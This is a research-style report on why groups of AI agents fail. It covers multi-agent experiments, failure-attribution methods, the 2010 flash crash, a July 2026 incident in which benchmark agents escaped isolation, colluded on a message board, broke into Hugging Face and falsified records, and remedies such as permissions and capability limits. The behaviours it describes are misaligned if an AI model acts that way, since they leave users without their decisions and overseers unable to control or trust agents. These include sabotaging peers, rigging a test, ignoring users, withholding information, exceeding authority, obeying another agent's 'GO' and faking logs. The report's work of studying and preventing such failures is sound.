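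This comparison comes much closer to testing capability, and its result goes against the capability explanation. But Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs also varied the number of agents, the capacity, the way they added randomness and the "personality" in each agent's prompt. They give no margins of error for the comparison. Personality alone had a much larger effect than the 19-point gap between large and small models. With three agents and a capacity of 1, groups of large models overloaded the system in 89% of rounds when given an optimistic prompt and 25% when given a cautious one. A slightly different mix of prompts could therefore account for the gap.

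The random rule is also a questionable standard, because the agents were told to maximise their own scores, not to prevent overloads. If all four agents seek access with a probability of about 65%, none can gain by changing its own probability, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this overload rate. Much of the gap between them and the random rule could therefore come from the payoffs, which reward an agent for staying away from an overload and penalise it only if it sought access. The larger models overloaded the system more often than even this self-interested rule would, so their result still needs an explanation.

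Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models find similar patterns in the same short history and so make the same choices. They could test this by running two sizes of one model with identical prompts and measuring how often the agents choose alike. If agents running the larger model did so more often, and overloads fell when each agent received a different history, their explanation would have good support.

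### Agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic compared how several generations of its Claude models behaved in groups. In one experiment, three agents running the same model shared one copy of a program, and each had to convert it into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. A single agent with any one of these instructions would have had no other agent to conflict with.

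With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or did not end within the four hours allowed.

The capability explanation fits the final outcomes here, but those outcomes leave out some of the harm. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, the agents made peace only after one had won by force. Anthropic notes that models better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner. In a similar conflict on a live system, an hour of sabotage could do damage that a later truce would not repair.

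A truce may not be what the users wanted, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents then stopped following their own users' instructions. The conflict ended peacefully, but the agents had settled a question that their users should have decided. In other runs the agents asked a human to decide, which is better, though both outcomes count as truces.

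### Facts split across a group

Another experiment tested whether groups could combine what their members knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these favoured the right option when combined. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 runs per model.

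Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs. After discussing the evidence, groups running on the other models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it ran on, so a buyer who tested only single agents would see no reason to prefer Mythos 5.

This is a good version of the single-agent test, because the models could solve the problem when one agent had all the facts. Splitting the facts therefore lowered performance by about 64 to 83 percentage points for most models and by about 15 for Mythos 5. Using a better model removed most of an interaction failure without any change to the group's rules, which is hard to reconcile with the view that capability doesn't matter once agents interact. But the remaining 15 points are due to the group,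 and giving one agent all the facts would have helped more than upgrading the model.

### Spotting an unreliable source

A group can also fail because a member believes false reports. Anthropic had one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The instructions didn't mention that any source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a careful reader could eventually notice that one source contradicted the honest ones.

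Newer models did better in every scenario. In the route-planning task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The sources followed a script, so this experiment measures one agent's judgement more than a group's behaviour. It helps explain why groups do better with more capable agents, since an agent can check sources against one another by itself.

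Anthropic warns of a tradeoff between trust and suspicion. An agent that doubts every unusual report will catch more lies, but it will also dismiss a colleague who alone holds the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did best both at combining facts and at resisting lies, so it must have been better at telling which reports to believe, not just more suspicious than the others. Neither task combined the two problems, though. A group in which some members lie and others hold unique facts would be a harder test.

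### Building software together

The shared coding experiment gave a less orderly result. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured how much of the agents' proposed code ended up in the finished program and how much the agents worked on the same files.

Groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but produced changes that clashed. With 80 agents, the Sonnet group proposed 876 changes and the Opus group 980, and most never reached the program. The share that reached it fell steeply as these groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

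Capability alone doesn't explain this order, because Sonnet is not Anthropic's most capable line of models. Sonnet 5 was the newest model in the comparison, and something in its training may have made it better at sharing work. Keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a failure. Human programmers often divide a project that way, and it works well if somebody makes sure the parts fit. No group managed this, since every model produced bad games that ran at unplayable speeds and had confusing controls. Assigning roles to the agents or putting one in charge made little difference.

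A stronger model helped a great deal when agents didn't depend on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 45 agents to search open-source software for security flaws. The Mythos Preview group found 266 and the Opus 4.8 group found 41. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't affect what the others find, so improving any agent adds to the total.

Anthropic concludes from these experiments that coordination doesn't simply follow from greater intelligence. The coding results and the Mythos models' early use of force support this. But Mythos 5 had the best reported results on conflict, split facts and unreliable sources, so capability may still matter. All the models were Claudes, and each generation was also trained differently, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from capability.

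### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Some group failures come from a conflict of interest, and in these cases a more capable agent may be better at looking after itself. Economists study such conflicts with public-goods games. Suppose three players have £1 each and can put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If everyone pays in, each ends up with £1.50. If one player keeps the pound while the other two pay in, that player ends up with £2 and the others with £1 each.

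In early studies, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than traditional models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested groups of four with every mix of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the older GPT-4o. Groups with o1 cooperated less and earned less in total. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players could also join an institution that punishes free-riders. Reasoning models free-rode much more often than traditional models, which almost never did, and earned less.

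Later work makes reasoning itself a less likely cause. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the one with the pot. When the models played once and were told to maximise their own points, all the recent ones almost always refused to cooperate, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents learned how similar their partner was to them before deciding whether to cooperate. Raising a Gemini model's reasoning effort through four levels changed its overall pattern little, though it made the switch from refusing to cooperating more abrupt. This is a cleaner test of reasoning than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, because the model stays the same.

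An agent that keeps its pound in a single game is also following its instructions correctly, so it may be a bad partner but it isn't incompetent. It is more useful to ask whether such agents can reach a good result when the rules allow them to. Tewolde and colleagues let players sign contracts, hand their decisions to a mediator or play the same partner repeatedly. Without any of these, the groups achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. Repeated play raised this to 59%, a mediator to 70% and contracts to 80%.

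Capable models generally made better use of these arrangements. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash earned about 87% of the gain from full cooperation, and GPT-4o earned 24%. Han's most capable model, by contrast, could work out what to do without added rules. But that ability can't remove a conflict of interest. Even a very capable agent has a reason to keep its pound unless a contract or the prospect of another round gives it a reason to pay in.

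Newer models also seem to understand the games better. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. Older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated at broadly similar rates overall. But in a variant where cooperating was always the best choice for the player, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did.

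The same understanding can lead an agent to exploit its partner in the last round. When the partner was generous, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round, since the partner could no longer retaliate. Claude 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and apparent emotions. All three models are capable and cooperated in every round of the easier variant, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

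### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents do well when they share a goal and can communicate freely, as they should if conflicts of interest are the whole problem. Each agent in a group of ten held some pieces of information and needed other pieces to finish its tasks. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy, and the instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue.

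To find out why groups failed, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In some runs the system made every useful request, and the agents only had to answer. In others the system answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and hand in finished tasks. These are the results for five of the eight models, as a share of what a perfect group could complete:

| Model | Normal conditions | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
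|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini's failures fit the capability explanation, because it did badly even when the system answered every request. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly in that condition but badly when it had to answer other agents' requests, so it could do the work but often didn't help. In about 39% of its written thoughts, it planned to withhold information or bargain with it, although nothing in the task rewarded bargaining. A small bonus for each piece of information sent raised its group's result from 17% to about 49% of the maximum.

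The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In normal conditions it answered 95% of requests, but its groups completed only a third as many tasks when the system made the agents' requests automatically. Agents that were unwilling to share would have done badly in both conditions. The automated requests may have changed how o3-mini behaved, so this part of the experiment doesn't measure willingness alone.

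Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general ability and its group's results. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relation in either direction remains possible. Stronger evidence comes from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could both do the work but whose groups ended up at 17% and 79%. Testing either model alone would not show whether it shares information with others.

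### Fixed habits in a changing situation

An agent can also cooperate reliably and still cause trouble. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) put players in groups of six, gave each player 40 units, and asked them to contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, the group faced a set risk of losing everything its members had kept. An equal split of the target is 2 units per player per round.

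Four of the five models contributed about this much at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five still contributed when there was no risk and the money was wasted. Several could correctly say which choice paid better at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. The capability explanation does not account well for agents that know the right answer and don't act on it, or for the models that noticed a missing detail in their instructions and never asked about it.

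Copies of one such model do well together when the risk is high, so the habit looks like good judgement, but in a mixed group it leaves no room for another player's shortfall. Suppose five players contribute 2 units in every round, and the sixth does the same except in the last round, when it contributes nothing. The pool reaches 118 and misses the target. If the risk of disaster is 90%, the five reliable players can expect to keep 2 units each instead of 20. The sixth saved 2 units but can expect to keep only 2.2, so it is worse off too. Huynh and colleagues found that a single agent's shortfall in the last round often made an otherwise successful group fail. They tested one model from each developer, so their results don't show whether a more capable model would have left a margin for error.

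### Failures that shrink, persist or grow

Better models most reduce the failures that an individual agent can prevent using information it already has. It can compare reports from different sources, mention a fact that nobody else has raised, or recognise that a supposed opponent is following different orders. Mythos 5 did these things far more often than earlier Claude models, and newer models recognised when cooperation was in their own interest. A firm whose groups of agents fail in these ways has good reason to try a better model.

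Other failures persist because no single agent can remove their cause. Incompatible instructions led to sabotage with every Claude model, even though the best one nearly always made peace later. Similarity between agents is another such cause. In Anthropic's experiments, agents in a writing workshop repeatedly gave their first stories the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", and agents in a repeated cooperation game all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. A better model may make each agent's choice more sensible without making the choices less alike, and a more consistent model could make them more alike.

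There is less evidence of failures that grow with capability. Johnson's experiment doesn't measure capability, and Mori and Johnson's comparison has too many other differences between runs to isolate its effect. Failures from forceful action more plausibly grow with capability, since a more able agent can shut others out sooner. GPT-5.2's last-round defections also show how foresight can work against a partner, but other capable models behaved differently in the same position. The ability to remember more can also do harm. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no record of past rounds and 25% with a record of 80 rounds, while Gemma 3 12B cooperated almost every time in both cases.

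The size of the group may matter as much as the model. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that adding agents can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences. These effects don't grow steadily with the number of agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote strategies, some selfish and some for the common good, for public-goods and similar games. The 512 simulated users tended to copy whichever kind of agent earned more. In the public-goods game, groups of 4 ended up with 65% of the best possible result, and groups of 64 with 4%. In a game about a shared natural resource, the figures were 91% and 15%.

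Small groups probably did better because some of them, by chance, contained only cooperative agents, whose success other users then copied. In a group of 64, a selfish agent is almost always present to take advantage of the rest. The models were the same in small and large groups, so a firm that upgrades its model and also runs many more agents could lose the benefit of the upgrade. None of these studies tested this by varying model size and group size together.

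## How have causes been assigned to real incidents?

Investigators can rarely rerun a real incident, so they have to work out its cause from records. Researchers who run experiments on groups of agents have more direct evidence, because they can change one condition and count the failures.

The most useful record of an AI agent is its trajectory, the full sequence of its reasoning, its actions and the results it received. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why even a complete trajectory is hard to interpret. An ordinary program often stops with an error message near the fault, but an agent can carry on after a wrong decision at step 7, and nobody may notice until step 50, when many later decisions depend on it.

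### A catalogue of group failures

The best-known attempt to classify group failures from such records is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Annotators read about 150 trajectories without a fixed list of categories, noted what went wrong, and merged similar notes until new trajectories showed no new kinds of failure. This gave 14 failure modes, which a language model then used to label more than 1,600 trajectories.

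The 14 modes fall into three groups:

- **System design:** an agent disobeys its task or its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input or acts against its own reasoning.
- **Verification:** the group stops too early, checks too little or checks wrongly.

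These headings only roughly separate errors by individual agents from errors of coordination. Hammond and colleagues would exclude any failure that could arise in much the same way with one agent, and a lone agent can drift off a task or act against its own reasoning. Of the six modes in the middle group, only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input clearly require a second agent. Conversely, a checking error counts as a verification failure even if the checker erred because it relied on another agent.

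Huo and colleagues take MAST as evidence that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. MAST's labels are good evidence that such problems are common in failed runs, but to show that interaction caused a particular failure, someone would also have to give the same task to a single agent.

### Finding the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure. They collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When, and people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

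Later methods give the model more help. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, describe a program that turns the rules of a task and the descriptions of its tools into checks. In one example, an agent reports that a shop has 11 kinds of T-shirt, and the program counts the T-shirts in the shop's data to see whether the number is right. A language model then reads the trajectory and the list of failed checks, and picks the step where the run went wrong. They tested this on 170 failed runs:

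| Source of the runs | Median number of steps | Right step, model alone | Right step, with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop | 36 | 30% | 43% |
| Diagnosis of faults in cloud services | 3 | 80% | 82.5% |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| A sample from MAST and Who&When | 10 | 52% | 61.5% |

The 82.5% figure comes from very short runs, where even a random guess would often be right. On the open-ended tasks, which are more like the work people now give to groups of agents, the method picked the wrong step almost two-thirds of the time. The figures are also slightly inflated because each is the best result from several versions of the method. They can't be compared directly with the 14.2% from 2025 because the runs, the models and the definition of the right step all changed.

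### Why the first error may not be the cause

The 44 runs on web and file tasks contained 295 errors, or nearly seven each. In one run, the human annotators of Who&When had blamed an early error by the agent directing the others. Barke and colleagues point out that this agent recovered by handing the work to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented the location of a file.

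Researchers therefore have to define which error counts as the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. Barke and colleagues choose the first error from which the agents never recover. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, choose the error whose later effects best explain the bad result. Investigators using different definitions could each correctly name a different step in the same trajectory.

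The definition in Who&When is counterfactual, like Lewis's account of a cause, but the annotators applied it by reading the trajectories and judging what would have happened. Bi and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew the cause of each failure, by taking successful runs and inserting an error that made each one fail. Their method found the inserted error in only 28% to 54% of cases.

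All these methods attribute a failure to one agent and one step, but some failures have no single responsible agent or step. This limitation matters more for group failures. Given the exchange between the two bookshops' pricing programs, AgentRx would have to select one program as the source of the failure, even though both were following their rules. None of its nine failure categories covers a breakdown between agents.

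### The flash crash of 2010

The 2010 flash crash is much better documented than most AI incidents. On 6 May the Dow Jones share index fell to nearly 1,000 points below its previous close. Much of that drop happened within minutes, and the index soon recovered most of the sudden loss. The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a full report on the crash that September.

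In their account, markets were already nervous when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to US share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared.

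For example, if 100,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell about 9,000 in the next. If the fast traders doubled the volume by reselling the same contracts to one another, the program would sell about 18,000. During one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

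Others have disputed how much the fund's program contributed to the crash. CME, the company that runs the exchange, replied that the program had made up less than 9% of the volume while it was active, and that more than half of its sales came while prices were rising. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) that the spoofing probably did not cause the crash, and blamed the state of the market combined with a badly executed sale.

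Researchers could test these explanations because the exchange had recorded the time of every trade and the account behind it. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared the fastest traders' behaviour on 6 May with their behaviour on the previous three days, and found that it did not change when prices fell. This supports the interaction explanation, because trading that had been harmless earlier that week became part of a crash once a large seller began selling regardless of price.

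The five-second pause was also an accidental experiment, because it stopped the programs from reacting to one another without changing any of them. The fund sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts while prices were recovering. If its sales had been enough to cause the crash, prices should have kept falling. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the pause also gave other buyers time to notice the low prices.

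A better selling program might have prevented the crash too. Once in the 12 months before the crash, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using methods that took account of price and time. That sale caused no crash, though it took place in a different market. The crash therefore probably depended on both a crude program and other programs' reactions to it, and Bundy and Hammond et al. were each describing part of the same failure.

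### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Without any person telling them to, some of the agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service, gained access to the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

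Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

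Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) states that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. Either way, the attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check which weakness they had used.

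Even this incident, which required great technical skill, depended partly on a mistake. If the agents had known how OpenAI would grade them, they could have submitted the flags days earlier. Submitting them would still have been cheating, but the agents would have had much less reason to attack another company.

### Three explanations of the attack

The attack might have come from capable agents that were misbehaving on their own, from training that taught agents to defer to one another, or from a group that made its members behave worse. These explanations can all be true together, but they lead to different predictions about what the agents would do without a group.

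There is good evidence that the misbehaviour started with individual agents. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, examined the attack in August 2026 in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. He wrote that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the research model's training runs. And in June, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare website in pursuit of an ordinary task.

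Individual misbehaviour doesn't explain the scale of the attack. Agents shared discoveries and stolen credentials, divided up the work and took over unfinished projects. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but they say that confirming this would take more experiments.

Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. But the agents that recruited these volunteers often looked for ones that had little budget left or already expected the grader to disqualify them. Such volunteers had little to lose, which weakens the evidence that they acted out of loyalty to the group.

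OpenAI believes that its agents generalised from their training to communicate through channels it had not approved. According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, as reported in the newsletter Understanding AI, the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. During one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

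One agent's behaviour fits this explanation particularly well. It had stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

The rise during training is still weak evidence about deference, because cheating became more common over the same period. The research model had also trained while an earlier message board existed, so it may have learned directly that such boards were useful, rather than by generalising from approved teamwork. Anderson considers that possibility more worrying, because any training that rewards success could then teach agents to collude. Anderson also notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.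 Anthropic probably trains its models for teamwork too, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Anderson leans toward the third explanation, that the group made its members' misbehaviour worse. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

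However, that figure doesn't measure the group's influence. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so hundreds of them could have seen the same opportunity and made the same choice without pressure from the others, which would be a correlated failure. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, which gave the others both a new opportunity and a new example to follow. The 533 had also stayed on the board for hours, so the sample may leave out agents that saw it and lost interest.

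Anderson acknowledges such problems and describes the conclusions as somewhat speculative. Agents that joined the group may already have been misbehaving, and the group may only have given them a justification. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

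Anderson knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the group. But OpenAI, in an account published on the same day as Anderson's, found that some agents refused to take part, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical", and that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model could therefore respond differently to the board, and it would help to know what the agents that refused had read or done beforehand.

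The evidence best supports a combination of causes, in which individual agents began to cheat and the group greatly increased what their cheating could achieve. It doesn't show whether the board made agents more willing to attack Hugging Face or only more able to do so.

### The comparison that would decide

To find out, researchers would need to give the same unsolved tasks to agents with and without a message board, in a sealed environment where the other company's systems are simulated. They would also need two versions of the model, one trained to work with other agents and one not. They should count attempts to attack the simulated company, not successes, because shared information makes success easier even if no agent becomes more willing to try. The explanations predict different results:

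| Main source of the attack | Agents alone | With a board, after teamwork training | With a board, without teamwork training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents already misbehaving | Many attempts | About as many as alone | About as many as alone |
| Training to defer | Few attempts | Many attempts | Few attempts |
| Influence of the group | Few attempts | Many attempts | Many attempts |

The researchers should choose at random which agents see the board. In July the agents that found it were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat, so they would probably have misbehaved more than average even without it. A further condition could show agents the same technical information with no sign that others were using it, to separate peer pressure from opportunity. If these agents attacked as often as those that saw the board, the information would matter more than the other agents' example.

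Nobody has published this comparison. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI could still run the comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol played a small part in the attack and might behave differently.

After the incident, OpenAI tested a different change by measuring how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler set-up used for research models. Like the restored prohibitions in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, this result suggests that the agents' instructions and surroundings were an important cause. It doesn't help to choose among the three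 explanations, because clear limits could restrain an agent cheating alone, a deferential agent or a member of a group.

### What incident databases would need to record

An outsider could not have learned most of this from the databases that Wang and colleagues searched, because the news reports in them usually describe the damage and quote the company. After the attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants these investigations to establish what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

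To tell the three causes apart, a database would need at least these details for each incident:

- the model and version, and whether its developer had trained it to work with other agents
- the agent's instructions, including any limits it had been given, and whether its task was possible
- what the agent was able to do, which safeguards and monitors were active, and when a person could have stepped in
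- how many agents were running, which of them shared a model, and what each could see of the others' work
- a timed record of what each agent read, reasoned and did
- how many similar runs ended without harm, and how many agents had the same opportunity and refused it
- whether anyone repeated the task with one thing changed, and what happened

Companies have reasons not to publish all of this evidence. For example, OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 direct quotations of its agents' private reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. A database could still record that the evidence exists, who holds it and which outsiders have examined it.

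The agents must also be unable to alter the records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 trajectories they studied contained actions or results that the agents had falsified. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the trajectories it gave to Wijk and colleagues, unless its graders and monitors use a different copy of the logs.

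Even if the records were complete and accurate, people couldn't read them all. Many of the trajectories ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the agent that analysed its trajectory did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on its own copies.

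## Does the cause change how failures should be prevented?

After an incident, a company usually has to change something before anyone knows what caused it. But a remedy that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another, or make it worse.

### Remedies for each cause

| Main cause | Remedies | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capability | A better model, more testing, training to ask for help | Wrong goals, and failures that come from how agents interact |
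| A single system that is too capable or too free to act | Narrower permissions, a person's approval for risky actions, limits on capability | Mistakes in the work the agent may still do |
| Interaction | Common rules, an identity for each agent, a way to settle disputes | Mistakes that each agent would make alone |

Copies of one model look alike in a log. If each copy has its own identity and a named owner, investigators can tell which one acted, and other agents can check whether it had the authority to make a request. One way to settle disputes is to require agents to stop and ask when their instructions conflict. Under that rule, the three Claude agents that sabotaged one another's work would have left the choice of programming language to their users. Han also found that rules can matter more than the model when groups lack the clues they need.

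Reliability engineers also match remedies to causes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort failures into four levels. They recommend validation and checks on sources for faulty components, and rollback and escalation to a person for agents that skip checks or retry endlessly. For agents that exceed their authority, they recommend minimal permissions and independent gates that the agent can't waive. For networks of agents, they suggest independent verification and circuit breakers. The circuit breakers would work roughly like the five-second pause that stopped trading programs in 2010. They warn that a severe incident can involve all four levels.

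### When a remedy makes another cause worse

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and gets 4% of them wrong. A clerk checks every payment and catches 90% of the errors, so 0.4% of payments go out wrong. The company then buys a better model that gets 1% of invoices wrong. Because the agent now seems reliable, the company stops having the clerk check payments, and 1% of them go out wrong, two and a half times as many as before. If the company had kept the clerk's checks, the rate could have fallen to 0.1%.

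The company then adds a second agent as a checker and expects it to catch 90% of the errors, as the clerk did. But the checker runs on the same model and reads the same invoices, so it tends to make the same mistakes. If it catches only 40% of the errors, 0.6% of payments still go out wrong, which is more than with the worse model and the clerk.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than it would if models made their errors independently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time.

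Reid and colleagues also describe an error that spread among agents from different companies in the AI Village, a public experiment where the agents share a digital workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

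Narrower permissions can create interaction problems too. A company that wants to limit each agent's power may split a job among several agents, which then have to pass work to one another. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds can send a refund request to one that is, and the second agent may treat the request as authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, since a message from another agent doesn't prove that a person approved the action.

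Approval steps fail when reviewers who receive hundreds of requests a day get tired and start approving them without reading them carefully. The company's records still show that a person approved everything.

Organising a group more tightly can also lead its agents to exceed their authority more often. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some centrally run groups, even as the groups completed more of their work. Anyone measuring only completed work would have seen this as an improvement. Adding a lead agent had similarly mixed results in *Worse Together*.

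### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a remedy for systems that are too capable. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI well enough. On 30 November chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit.

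Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. They also argue that shared rules would stop the most cautious company from falling behind its competitors. When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, it did so to its own disadvantage and without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress first, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

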